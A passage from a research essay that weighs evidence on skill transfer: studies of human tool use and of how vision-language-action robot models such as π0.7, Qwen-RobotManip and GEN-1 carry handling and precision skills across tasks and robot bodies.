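*Shaping the physical world to our ends* describes the older explanation, that the brain stores the usual movements for each familiar tool and the damage disrupts them. Unlike the newer explanation, it predicts that patients who have lost only these movements should do as well as anyone else with a tool nobody has seen before, because nobody has stored movements for it. But *How Our Cognition Shapes and Is Shaped by Technology* reports that patients have the same difficulties when solving mechanical problems with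 novel tools. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* also notes a strong association between how well these patients use ordinary tools and how well they solve mechanical problems.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the older view, but it doesn't prove that using familiar tools and solving mechanical problems depend on a single ability. Strokes usually damage large areas of the brain, so one stroke can impair two separate abilities. *The neural basis of human tool use* points out that trouble with tools and trouble copying meaningless gestures may occur together only because the areas responsible are next to each other. The same could be true of trouble with familiar tools and trouble with mechanical problems.

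Osiurak's group pooled earlier scans and found that area PF, a small part of the left inferior parietal lobe towards the back of the brain, is strongly active when people judge whether a mechanical action is appropriate (*Effects of dividing attention on memory*). *The cortical thickness of the area PF* links the thickness of this area to people's scores on a test of physical understanding. However, skill at picturing objects in space accounted for all of that link, so the area may support something broader than technical reasoning. A summary of 70 imaging comparisons in *fNIRS-Based Differences in Cortical Activation during Tool Use* found that the wider region is also active when people only recognise or name a tool. Supporters of the stored-movement view count that in their favour, but the scans alone do not decide between the two views.

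Memory probably matters too. *Response*, a reply to Osiurak's group, accepts that reasoning may be enough when a tool's function is fairly obvious, but argues that it may not be for many complex tools. It cites patients with severe loss of general knowledge, who also became worse at using tools. This limits how much the hypothesis can explain about engineering, which requires a great deal of specific knowledge as well as reasoning. People can't work out how to run a chemical plant by looking at the control panel, the way they can see what a knife is for.

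### Pliers and sentences

One recent result looks like far transfer between practical work and language. In *Tool use and language share syntactic processes and neural patterns*, Thibault, Py and colleagues (2021) found that practice with a tool helped people understand complicated sentences, and that practice with such sentences helped them use the tool.

*Using Mechanical Tools Improves Our Language Skills* (2021) is an announcement from Inserm, the French health research institute, about a study it took part in. Participants spent 30 minutes putting small pegs into holes with 30-centimetre pliers. Before and after, they read French sentences such as "The scientist whom the poet admires writes an article" and judged whether statements about them were true. They became better at these difficult sentences, while people who had used their bare hands or had no training did not improve in this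 way.

Brozzoli, Thibault and colleagues, in *Tool use and syntactic skills improve each other*, a conference summary of the work, list four experiments:

- 20 people had brain scans. Planning to use the tool and reading complex sentences activated overlapping parts of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to control movement. Planning bare-handed movements did not show this overlap.
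- 78 people trained with either the tool or a bare hand, and only the tool improved their understanding of the most complex sentences.
- 39 people took part in a similar comparison with a third group, who used their hands under restrictions that imitated the pliers. That group did not improve as the tool group did, so the difficulty of the movements was probably not the cause.
- 48 people practised either complex or simpler sentences. Only the complex ones made them better with the tool.

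These controls are fairly careful, and better than those in many brain-training studies. But neither the announcement nor the conference summary reports how large the improvements were, so they are hard to compare with the figures for chess and music.

In a follow-up, *Simple and complex tool use improve language syntax comprehension*, Py, Grosbras and colleagues tested four groups of 20 people. Two groups moved pegs with a tool and two with their hands, and in each pair one group made single movements while the other made sequences of up to three. Only the tool groups became better at understanding sentences. This supports the original finding but complicates the explanation the researchers had suggested, that a tool adds a level of nesting to an action, much as a clause sits inside a sentence. If nesting were all that mattered, the longer sequences of hand movements should have helped too.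 *Brain Plasticity at the Interface Between Tool Use and Syntax*, a project proposal by Brozzoli (2026), says it is still unknown which features of tool use produce the benefit.

There are other reasons for caution. Sala and colleagues calculate that an experiment with 20 people in each group will usually miss a difference between the groups unless the true effect is about 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for half an hour's practice. The follow-up is not an independent replication, because some of the same researchers worked on both studies. *Comments to Thibault et al* (Péron, Gruber and Grandjean, 2022) is a published response to the original paper.

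The benefit may also be temporary. The original team's summary, which Bownds (2021) reprinted, gives two possible mechanisms: short-term change within the shared brain network, and priming, in which one task activates parts of the brain that the next task also needs. If priming is the whole explanation, practice with pliers is like a warm-up, and the benefit might be gone the next day. Testing the participants again a week later would help show whether it lasts.

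### The same ability, but separate practice

The evidence for technical reasoning is compatible with the evidence against far transfer. People may use one ability to understand knives, levers and engines without improving that ability much each time they use it. Similarly, a person uses the same eyes to read and to drive, but years of reading don't make anyone a better driver. Practice mostly adds knowledge and habits suited to the task being practiced, and these help with another task only to the extent that it needs the same ones.

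Both findings are therefore compatible with the argument about engineers, because a capacity for learning technical work can exist before any training. Someone who has chipped stone axes for years may have an advantage at designing rockets where the two jobs share a principle, such as how materials crack under stress, but would still have to learn nearly everything else.

The human evidence is weakest on savings, meaning whether learning one craft reduces the time needed to learn another. Giving people chess lessons and then a reasoning test does not measure this. A good experiment might train one group in a craft such as woodwork and another in something equally demanding but unrelated, such as a foreign language. Both groups would then learn a second craft, and the researchers would count the hours each took to reach the same standard.

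The results for chess and music are evidence about AI only if training an AI is more like a lifetime of practice than like evolution, and Soares and Pope disagree about whether it is.

### Why differences between people don't settle it

People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistic called the g factor, short for "general". One ability may be behind all of them, but the pattern is not direct evidence of that.

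But test scores can rise and fall together even if no single ability is needed for all the tests. Suppose three independent skills, A, B and C, vary equally between people. One test depends equally on A and B, another on B and C, and the third on A and C. Each pair of tests shares one skill, so its scores have a correlation of 0.5. One general factor could account for all three correlations perfectly, although no skill is common to all three tests. We can't tell from correlations alone whether real tests work like this or depend on one ability.

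Two skills can also be correlated because both depend on something else. In 2019 Brozzoli's team reported in *Language as a Tool* that people who were better with a tool were also better at producing sentences, and considered whether executive functions, such as holding information in mind, might explain the correlation. This was one reason for the later experiments, in which people practised one skill and then took a test of the other.

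Even if g does reflect one real ability, it describes how people differ, while the argument about engineers is about what nearly all people have in common. People type with their hands, but having hands explains almost none of the difference in typing speed between two office workers, because both have them. In the same way, a capacity that every healthy person has to the same degree would contribute nothing to g, however important it was for inventing technology. And whatever makes some people learn faster than others, such as better health or schooling, may have little to do with why humans build rockets and chimpanzees don't.

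Sala and colleagues say that people excel in several fields because they learn faster, not because skill in one field transfers to the next. That is a reasonable explanation of why some people are good at both physics and the violin, but finding out what separates humans from other apes requires comparing species. For example, brain scans have shown that a section of the left inferior parietal lobe responds specifically to tool use in humans but not in monkeys. This is the right kind of comparison, although monkeys are more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are, and a difference in brain activity doesn't show how much faster a human would learn a new craft.

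## Robots that carry handling skills to new bodies and tasks

Researchers can test transfer in practical work more directly with robots than with people, because a robot has practised only what is in its training data. In principle, they could list all of that practice, which would be impossible for a person such as a carpenter.

Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from pictures and text to describe and answer questions about scenes. They then train it on demonstrations to predict what the person controlling the robot did next. Given an instruction such as "tidy the dresser", many VLAs first produce a smaller one, such as "pick up the necklace". The model turns this and the current images into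 a short run of movements, perhaps a second long, expressed as numbers. These give either the angle of each joint or how far each hand should shift and turn, along with how far its gripper should close. The robot carries out part of the run, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts again.

The numbers mean different things on different robots, so it isn't obvious that practice with one robot should help with another. Researchers call the particular body that a model controls, with its arms, hands, joints and cameras, an embodiment. Open X-Embodiment (2023), which pooled recordings from many laboratories' robots, was an early sign that the pooled data can help each robot.

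### Human hands as one more robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated the human hand as one more kind of robot body. They recorded 14 hours of people doing household jobs while wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software reconstructed how each hand moved in three dimensions, and the researchers wrote the movement in nearly the same form as a robot arm's, as a shift and a turn from the current position. They left out how far the hand was open, which is hard to estimate from video, so the model had to learn from robot recordings alone when to close its gripper.

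The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, on half human recordings and half robot recordings of the most similar task. The training did not match individual human movements to robot ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the robot recordings only. Each test included something that appeared only in the human recordings.

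| Task | What only the human recordings covered | Robot recordings only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into two cartons by colour | The idea of sorting | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the others give the share of objects that ended up in the right place. Each figure rests on only 20 to 40 attempts, so luck could account for some of the rise on the dresser task, but it is unlikely to explain the rise on the spice rack. In the task with nine objects on a table, the gain was about one object.

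The egg result is the most informative. A robot that puts eggs into cartons at random gets about half of them right, and the copy trained without human recordings did only slightly better. The robot recordings never showed sorting by colour, so the improvement with human recordings must have come from what people did in the videos, rather than from extra training alone. This is less certain for the kitchen and the bedroom, because the researchers did not train a copy on human recordings of an unrelated job.

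The robot could already pick up an egg and place it in a carton, so it learned little about eggs beyond where to put them. This is near transfer, and much of it concerns the purpose of a movement rather than the movement itself.

Kareer and colleagues tested this distinction on the spice rack and dresser tasks, where one part of the system chooses the next small instruction and another carries it out. They gave the human recordings to only one part at a time. Neither version did as well as the one in which both parts had the recordings, so both parts learned something from people. When only the choosing part had the recordings, the robot would respond to "pick up the spice bottle" by picking up a bottle that was already on the tray. When only the moving part had them, the choosing part kept issuing that instruction long after the robot had picked up the bottle.

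On the eggs and the dresser, fine-tuning on human recordings worked about as well as fine-tuning on a similar amount of data from the robot that would do the job. On the table task, human recordings led to a score of 25%, against 65% with the robot's own data. The researchers also collected 400 demonstrations of table clearing on a different robot arm, a UR5. These helped the target robot too, but again less than its own recordings did. For that task at least, human recordings seem to have transferred to the robot in much the same way as recordings from another robot.

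### Why the gain needed varied pretraining

Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment from six starting points. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the combinations of scene and task in the company's data for the target type of robot. The last was pretrained on all of the combinations and on data from many other robots.

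Adding human recordings did not help at 0% or 25% of the combinations. On the dresser task, it also did not help at 50% and may even have made the robot worse. At 75% and above, the gains were large, and they were larger after pretraining on other robots.

In the egg task, more varied pretraining did little for the robot's ability to sort eggs but greatly improved its ability to learn egg sorting from people. As pretraining became more varied, the robot's score on eggs soon stopped rising without human recordings but kept rising with them. This counts against the simplest explanation, that a better model does better at everything. The improvement in learning is close to what savings are meant to measure, and a test of the pretrained model before fine-tuning would not have shown it.

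Kareer and colleagues think that a model trained on little variety learns from human and robot recordings separately. A model trained on the same job done in many rooms by many robot arms must learn a description of the job that doesn't depend on the arm, and that description also fits a human hand. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Training on a quarter of the combinations presumably also meant using far fewer recordings, so the amount of data may have mattered too.

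They also looked at the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that a network uses to encode information. They averaged part of this activity for each recording and plotted the averages in two dimensions, with similar patterns close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot recordings formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more varied, even though every version had the same fine-tuning afterwards.

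The overlap fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because more pretraining could have produced both the overlap and the better scores without one causing the other. The plotted activity also corresponded roughly to the task, so the overlap may only mean that the model recognised egg sorting whether a human or a robot was doing it. A network could do that and still control a hand and a gripper in unrelated ways. A stronger test would disturb the shared patterns, as researchers sometimes do with language models, and check whether the benefit of human recordings disappears.

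### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. Its training data included demonstrations from many robots, human videos, material from the web, and a large number of clumsy or failed attempts by earlier models. A model that learns by imitation has trouble with such a mixture because it tends to average the different ways of doing a task and to copy the bad ones along with the good.

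The solution in *π0.7*, a technical report by Ai, Amin and colleagues, was to add context to each recording. Labels give the current step in words, how long the attempt took, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. Some recordings also come with a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Training leaves out parts of this context at random so the model can work without them. When people use the robot, they ask for quality 5, high speed and no mistakes, and a separate image generator can supply the pictures.

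The researchers tested the labels by training eight versions of the model on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of a set of laundry-folding recordings, with and without labels. The model kept improving as worse recordings were added with labels, but more data could make it worse without them. The poor recordings were useful in both cases, but the model benefited reliably only when labels distinguished them from good ones. A finding of negative transfer may therefore reflect how researchers prepared the data as well as how the tasks are related.

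π0.7 folded T-shirts in 80% of attempts on a pair of UR5e arms, which are industrial arms with simple grippers. Physical Intelligence had recorded none of its laundry folding on those arms and most of it on a smaller, much lighter two-armed robot. Ten human operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots and knew the task from the smaller robot, succeeded in 80.6% of their first attempts on the UR5e arms. They completed 90.9% of the steps on average, compared with 85.6% for the model.

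π0.7 had to use different movements from the ones it had learned. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the larger arms, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape and position better. To put a shirt in a bag, the small robot needs one arm to hold the bag open, but a single UR5e arm is tall enough to drop the shirt in by itself, and the model did it that way.

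The model had already trained on other jobs with the UR5e pair, such as putting a bag into a backpack, and may have learned the grip from above there. It had also trained on the folding task with another robot, so only the combination of task and arms was new. Researchers call this compositional generalization, solving a new task by combining pieces learned in different ones. Ai and colleagues don't compare the result with a model that had practised folding on the UR5e, so it's unclear exactly how much training the earlier practice saved. In general, they report success rates that often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data and are 60–80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

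The benefit shrank as the bodies became less alike, at least for older models. When several kinds of robot had practised setting a table, π0.5 and its successors π0.6 and π0.7 could all do it on a robot that had not. When only the large arms had practised packing a backpack, π0.5 did badly on the small robot, but the two newer models coped. On the shirt-bagging task, where the skill had to transfer from two small arms to one large one, π0.7 did far better than π0.5 and π0.6.

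Ai and colleagues also ran a comparison that helps answer the question Kareer and colleagues left open. They trained one version of the model without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. The version without the varied data did much worse on short tasks that were new to it, while the other did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Variety therefore matters separately from quantity, at least for tasks such as pressing the plunger of a coffee press or scooping rice into a cooker.

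π0.7, a single model, also matched specialist versions of its predecessor at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, but this is limited evidence of transfer. Each specialist had been trained with RL for one job, and π0.7 learned from recordings of those specialists at work. A version trained without recordings of earlier models' attempts did worse on all of these tasks. The result shows that one network can hold many skills at a high standard, but it doesn't show whether learning one skill helped with another, because a network that stored each skill separately could have performed just as well.

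### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. According to the company's own post, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when given just the overall instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer.

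The company then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. After that, the robot could load the air fryer without a person's instructions about as well as it had with them, and nobody had to record new arm movements. The earlier training had therefore supplied most of the movements but not the plan, which the system learned from the spoken instructions. A user who knows how to do a job could use this method to get a robot to do work that its developers never trained it for. This matters more for misuse than whether the robot can do the work unaided.

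The novelty of the task is disputed. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from DROID, a public collection of recordings made with a Franka robot arm. In its post, the company describes all of these as "quite different" from what the robot did in the test. But as The Decoder points out in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the DROID clip in the company's video shows the arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. Apart from the object and the robot, this is nearly the same task.

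Ai and colleagues had answered the general form of this objection in their report. They accept that with so much data it is hard to say which tasks are really new, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" behaviour from other situations. They argue that such remixing is compositional generalization, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is wholly new or a new combination of familiar parts.

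That answer is reasonable for someone who wants a robot to cook, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a robot could learn a dangerous procedure without recordings of anything similar. Physical Intelligence could test whether π0.7 needed the DROID clip by removing all the air fryer recordings and retraining the model, though this would be expensive.

Part of the result also holds even if the objection is correct. The DROID arm is a different robot from the one in the test, so even a close copy of the clip's behaviour would be transfer between bodies. And a person had to tell the model the order of the steps, which should not have been necessary if it could reproduce the whole procedure from memory.

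Some of the company's other results are harder to explain by similar recordings in the training data. In that data, robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.5 and π0.6 had trouble departing from this pattern, while π0.7 could put the dishes in the bin. π0.7 must have learned the objects and destinations separately enough to swap them. Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests on its own robots, with tasks it chose.

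### Giving every robot the same format

Pooling data from many robots works only if a model can match the same action across different robots. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) studies this with a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on about 38,100 hours of data from public sources. Nearly two thirds of this data is synthetic. To make it, the team took 1,933 hours of video of people using their hands, erased the hands and drew in the arms of 15 kinds of robot making the same movements.

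Robot datasets record movement inconsistently. One may give joint angles and another the gripper's position relative to the robot's base, and even datasets from the same model of robot can measure the angles differently. The Qwen Team therefore wrote every movement as a list of 80 numbers with a fixed place for each kind of information, such as the joints of the left arm. Places that a robot doesn't use stay empty and don't count in training. The team also described each gripper's movement relative to the camera's view, so two arms that move left in the picture have similar numbers even if the arms are different.

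To test how much this format matters, the team fine-tuned the model on 6,000 demonstrations from one two-armed robot, the CobotMagic, and only 130 from another, an ARX. They then gave the ARX ten attempts at each of four tasks for which it had no demonstrations. They repeated the test with two other versions of the model. One put each robot's own numbers one after another and filled the remaining space with zeros. The other kept the fixed places but did not describe the gripper's movement in the shared way.

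| Task on the ARX robot | Full shared format | No fixed places | No shared gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack plates | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Stack blocks | 5/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Put fruit on a plate | 7/10 | 3/10 | 5/10 |
| Put rubbish in a bucket | 7/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| All | 55% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Forty attempts per version is a small number, but the difference is too large to be luck. The ARX tasks needed skills similar to ones the CobotMagic had practised, but the other versions could not use them. So two tasks can have a lot in common without a network learning to use it. If the arguments about shared subproblems are right for robots, they probably need this qualification.

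The format also affected whether more data helped. The team trained versions on between 1% and 100% of the recordings and measured how well they predicted movements in 154 tasks absent from the training data. Errors fell steadily as the data grew when the format had a fixed place for each kind of information. Without fixed places, predictions of gripper movement were much worse and improved erratically.

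This can be reconciled with Kareer and colleagues' report that their model learned to relate human and robot movements without any explicit alignment. They had already written both kinds of movement as shifts and turns of a hand, which is a good part of what the Qwen Team's format does, and the model learned the rest from varied pretraining. The shirt-folding result is harder to reconcile, because π0.7 controlled the UR5e arms through their joint angles, and Ai and colleagues saw no noticeable advantage in describing the gripper's movement instead.

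In the Qwen Team's simulations, joint angles transferred badly. The team fine-tuned models on one robot and tested them on three others. On the UR5, the model succeeded in 4.1% of attempts when it controlled the joints and 22.8% when it used the camera-based description. The results may differ from π0.7's because π0.7's training included other UR5e tasks, while the Qwen model's fine-tuning used only the first robot. The camera-based version did best on the ARX, which looks and moves most like the robot in the fine-tuning data, succeeding in 42.9% of attempts. On the Franka arm, which differs most from that robot, it succeeded in 5.9%, although the pretraining data contained many recordings of Franka arms.

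### Which parts come from where

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* also helps distinguish the benefit of training on other robots from the benefit of training on pictures and text. The team fine-tuned two versions of the model on the same simulated tasks, one with robot pretraining and one without. In scenes like those in the fine-tuning data, they performed about equally well, at 73.2% and 71.6%. When the team changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height all at once, the pretrained version fell to 62.6% and the other to 22.6%. Testing only in familiar scenes would have missed almost all of the benefit of training on other robots.

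Another set of tests changed one thing at a time. New lighting, backgrounds and wording barely affected the performance of the version without robot pretraining, presumably because it had already learned to handle such changes from web images and text. But when the arm started from an unusual position, that version scored 44.9%, against 75.5% for the pretrained one, so knowledge of how arms move seems to come from robot data.

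Combining steps into longer tasks is still difficult. In simulated kitchen tasks, the Qwen model succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at basic skills, but in only 20.1% of longer tasks it had trained on and 14.9% of new ones. Most of the drop came from the length of the tasks, and fairly little from their novelty. This fits the air fryer case, where the robot could make the movements but needed help with the sequence.

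The Qwen Team also ran most of these tests itself, but it entered the model under another name in an outside benchmark, RoboChallenge, which sets 30 tasks on four kinds of real robot. The organisers supply demonstrations of the tasks, so the benchmark measures how well one model learns many tasks, not whether it can do new ones. The Qwen model succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 37% for the runner-up, DM0, and about 18% for π0.5. The gap between the top two models varied widely by task. On one of the robots, DM0 opened a drawer nine times out of ten and the Qwen model never did, while the Qwen model sorted electronic products half the time and DM0 never did. If all the tasks relied on a single handling skill, the better model would probably lead more consistently.

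A model may be able to do some simple handling without any robot training. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary vision-language model control of a robot arm. They drew the directions in which the gripper could move onto the picture from the wrist camera, and gave the model the distance to the nearest surface. The model output a direction, a distance in centimetres and an angle as text, and conventional software calculated how to move the joints.

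Without robot data, Yi and colleagues' model grasped a cucumber in 93% of attempts, closed a laptop every time and folded a towel in a third of attempts. It averaged 79% over six such tasks. π0.5, which had trained on robots before, averaged 44% after 10 demonstrations of each task, 76% after 30 and 97% after 50. So with what it had learned from pictures and text, plus the drawn axes and the distance reading, the model did about as well on these tasks as π0.5 did after 30 demonstrations of each. But it generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg, putting a ring over a peg, and opening a drawer to put something inside. This suggests that pictures and text can teach a robot roughly where to move, but not how to do long or exact work.

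## Precision work that robots still practise task by task

Robots have mostly shown transfer on forgiving tasks like folding, where a shirt is still folded if one sleeve ends up a centimetre out of place. Other tasks need more precision. A plug that is a few millimetres off, for example, won't go into its socket. It is less clear whether this precision transfers between tasks, or only the general steps, such as which object to pick up and where to take it.

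In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues describe a robot that drives a screw three millimetres thick with an electric screwdriver. The tip has to line up with the screw to within a millimetre. The robot grips the screwdriver about 10 centimetres from the tip, so a one-degree error at the wrist moves the tip by about 1.7 millimetres.

Force matters as well as position. An Ethernet plug catches on the edge of the port if the robot pushes hesitantly or at a slight angle. Cameras can't measure how hard the plug is pressing, and the robot's hand often hides the point of contact.

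Small errors also accumulate over a long job. A slightly crooked grip at the start can make the last step impossible. Even if errors are independent, a robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 95% of the time completes the whole job only about 60% of the time.

### Practising the last few millimetres

Physical Intelligence's model π0.6 could usually pick up the screwdriver, but it was slow and unreliable at lining up the tip with the screw. Xu and colleagues at the company developed a way for a robot to practise only the most exact part of a task. They tried it on four tasks: driving the screw, threading a zip tie through its slot, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger.

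For each task, they collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned π0.6 on them. They then stopped changing the large model and used RL to train a much smaller network that adjusts the movements π0.6 proposes. The small network receives the proposed movement, the state of the arm, and a compressed summary of π0.6's internal activity, which the researchers call the RL token. It learns to choose the movement *a* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

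−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

*x* is the current situation and *ã* is the movement π0.6 proposed. Q, learned from earlier attempts, estimates how likely the movement is to lead to success and how soon. The other term grows as the movement departs from the proposal, and β sets its weight. The robot therefore looks for improvements close to what it already does. On the Ethernet task, removing this term reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method.

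The robot attempted each task 400 to 1,000 times, which took 15 minutes to 5 hours of actual movement. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct the robot. On the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. When the robot had to do the whole job, including picking everything up, mistakes in the early stages lowered its success rate, but Xu and colleagues report that practice still improved success by 40% on the screw task and 60% on the zip tie task.

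π0.6 was already fairly reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, so practice mainly made it faster. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median Ethernet insertion took 228 time steps before practice and 66 afterwards. At 50 steps a second, that is a fall from 4.6 seconds to 1.3. People controlling the robot remotely took 2.9 seconds. The training took two hours, most of which went on resetting the equipment between attempts.

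Practice also changed how the robot inserted the plug. Before, it often touched the port, backed away and tried again. Afterwards, it usually pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept up the pressure and wiggled it. None of the human demonstrations included this wiggling, so the robot learned it through practice.

But the robot practised each task separately. Each had its own demonstrations and its own small network, which started from scratch. Xu and colleagues do not report whether a robot that had practised with the Ethernet cable learned to plug in the charger any faster, which would have been a good test of whether precision transfers.

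### What broad training contributes

Broad training seems to help with the precise part of a task. When Xu and colleagues replaced the RL token, which is drawn from π0.6's internal activity, with the output of a standard image-recognition network, the robot completed only half as many Ethernet insertions in the same time. π0.6's internal activity must therefore contain useful information that the network's output lacks. But π0.6 had already trained on demonstrations of the same task, so some of the benefit may have come from those.

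The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday jobs that are hard for robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes an attempt at these tasks with a model based on π0.6. The robot used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and the sock needed about eight.

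The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier robot training. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average. Broad robot training was therefore essential with this amount of data, but it was not enough for reliable work. These averages combine precise tasks, such as using the key, with less precise ones, such as wiping a counter.

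Two of the gold-medal tasks were physically impossible for the robot, so skills transferred from other tasks could not have helped. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules did not allow.

The highest success rates come from another robotics company, Generalist, which announced its model GEN-1 in April 2026. Generalist claims an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. The averages match the three tasks for which it gives separate figures:

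| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist says that each GEN-1 result needed only about an hour of robot data. The pretraining used more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while they worked, but no robot data. The model therefore had to learn both the task and how to control the robot from that one hour or so of data.

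Generalist ran these tests itself on tasks it chose, and it says GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task it has tried. The rise from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1 came from more pretraining, but also from RL and new ways of running the model. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence about broad training, because it comes from comparing GEN-0 with and without pretraining.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that more pretraining raised success rates after 5.6 hours of practice on a task. The highest rates still required a lot of data from the task itself. Pretraining helped GEN-0 much less with packing phones than with folding boxes. Fitting a phone into its case is arguably the most exact of the three tasks tested, so broad training may help less where precision matters more, but one task is weak evidence for that.

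### Whether one task helps with a related one

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests transfer between related tasks, using simulated robot arms with five-fingered hands that each have 123 touch sensors. It groups 30 tasks into six families by the hand's main action, such as pressing a button, turning something or fitting two parts together. Each family has four practice tasks with 50 demonstrations each and one new task with only eight, for a total of 1,248 demonstrations across all families. In the turning family, for example, the robot practises on a tap, a mouse wheel, a coffee machine and a kettle lid, and the new task is to set a dishwasher knob.

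The researchers trained six models on the practice tasks and the new tasks together. π0.5 did best overall but succeeded in only 24.4% of attempts. On the new tasks it succeeded in 12.3%, and no model exceeded 15%. Two versions of Diffusion Policy, a much smaller type of model without broad pretraining, did slightly better than π0.5 on the new tasks. π0.5's broad training probably included little data from five-fingered hands, which may be why it gave no advantage on those tasks.

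To measure transfer, Cheng and colleagues compared models that had only the eight demonstrations of a new task with models that also had the 200 from its family. The related practice raised π0.5's average success on the new tasks by 4.2 percentage points. The researchers also tried practice from other families, a control that most robot studies lack. The results for the dishwasher knob include KineDex, a model that uses the touch sensors:

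| Training data | π0.5 | Diffusion Policy | KineDex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight demonstrations of the knob only | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| With practice at turning things | 46% | 43% | 55% |
| With practice at pressing buttons | 40% | 27% | 39% |
| With practice at moving things in and out of cupboards and drawers | 32% | 41% | 51% |

Practice at turning things helped all three models most. It raised Diffusion Policy's score by 15 points and KineDex's by 13, but practice with cupboards and drawers raised them by 13 and 9. Most of the improvement in these two models therefore seems to come from general experience with the arm and hand, and only a little from turning in particular. Each figure is based on 100 attempts, so differences of about ten points could be luck, though it is somewhat reassuring that turning practice came out best for every model.

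The order of training also mattered, and even closely related practice can do harm if it is badly scheduled. When π0.5 practised on the other turning tasks first and only then on the dishwasher knob, its success rate was 8%, compared with 36% with no related practice. The version that reached 46% used the same tasks and demonstrations.

The assembly tasks, which require the most precision, include putting the cap on a pen and a plug into a socket. The best model succeeded in 5.3% of attempts at the practice tasks and 2% at the new one, which was to slide a pair of scissors into a sheath. Related practice did not raise π0.5's success rate on the scissors. But the models had hardly learned the practice tasks and so had little precision to carry over, which means this result doesn't show that precision fails to transfer. On the practice tasks, π0.5 averaged 28 out of 100 for partial progress,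 roughly the score for picking up one or both of the parts without fitting them together.

Touch sensors helped only slightly. KineDex succeeded in 3.6% of assembly attempts with its touch sensors and 3.2% when the researchers retrained it without them. In the turning family, it succeeded in 44.4% of attempts with them and 40.0% without. The simulated sensors measure how hard something presses on the hand but not how it drags sideways, so better sensors might help more. Learning only by imitation probably held these models back too. The real robots that became good at plugs and screws had also practised by trial and error.

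### How much practice earlier training saves

Cheng and colleagues found that on five of the six new tasks, eight demonstrations plus the 200 related ones gave an average result between those of 16 and 32 demonstrations of the new task alone. The related demonstrations therefore cut the number of new-task demonstrations needed by roughly 50% to 75%, or (16 − 8) / 16 to (32 − 8) / 32. This reduction is in addition to whatever π0.5 had gained from its broad pretraining. A developer who also had to record the related demonstrations would need 208 in total, far more than the 16 to 32 it would take to learn the new task directly.

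The estimate applies only to reaching an average success rate of about 14%, and nearly all of those successes came from a button and the dishwasher knob. It provides almost no evidence about assembly, and it doesn't show how much practice a robot would save in reaching 99% success.

The other studies lack the figures needed for this calculation. Xu and colleagues report how much practice π0.6 needed, but not how much a robot without π0.6 would need to do equally well. In the Robot Olympics, the model without robot training never completed a task, so nobody knows how many more hours it would have needed. Generalist says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, but GEN-0 already had broad pretraining, so this doesn't measure the saving over learning from scratch.

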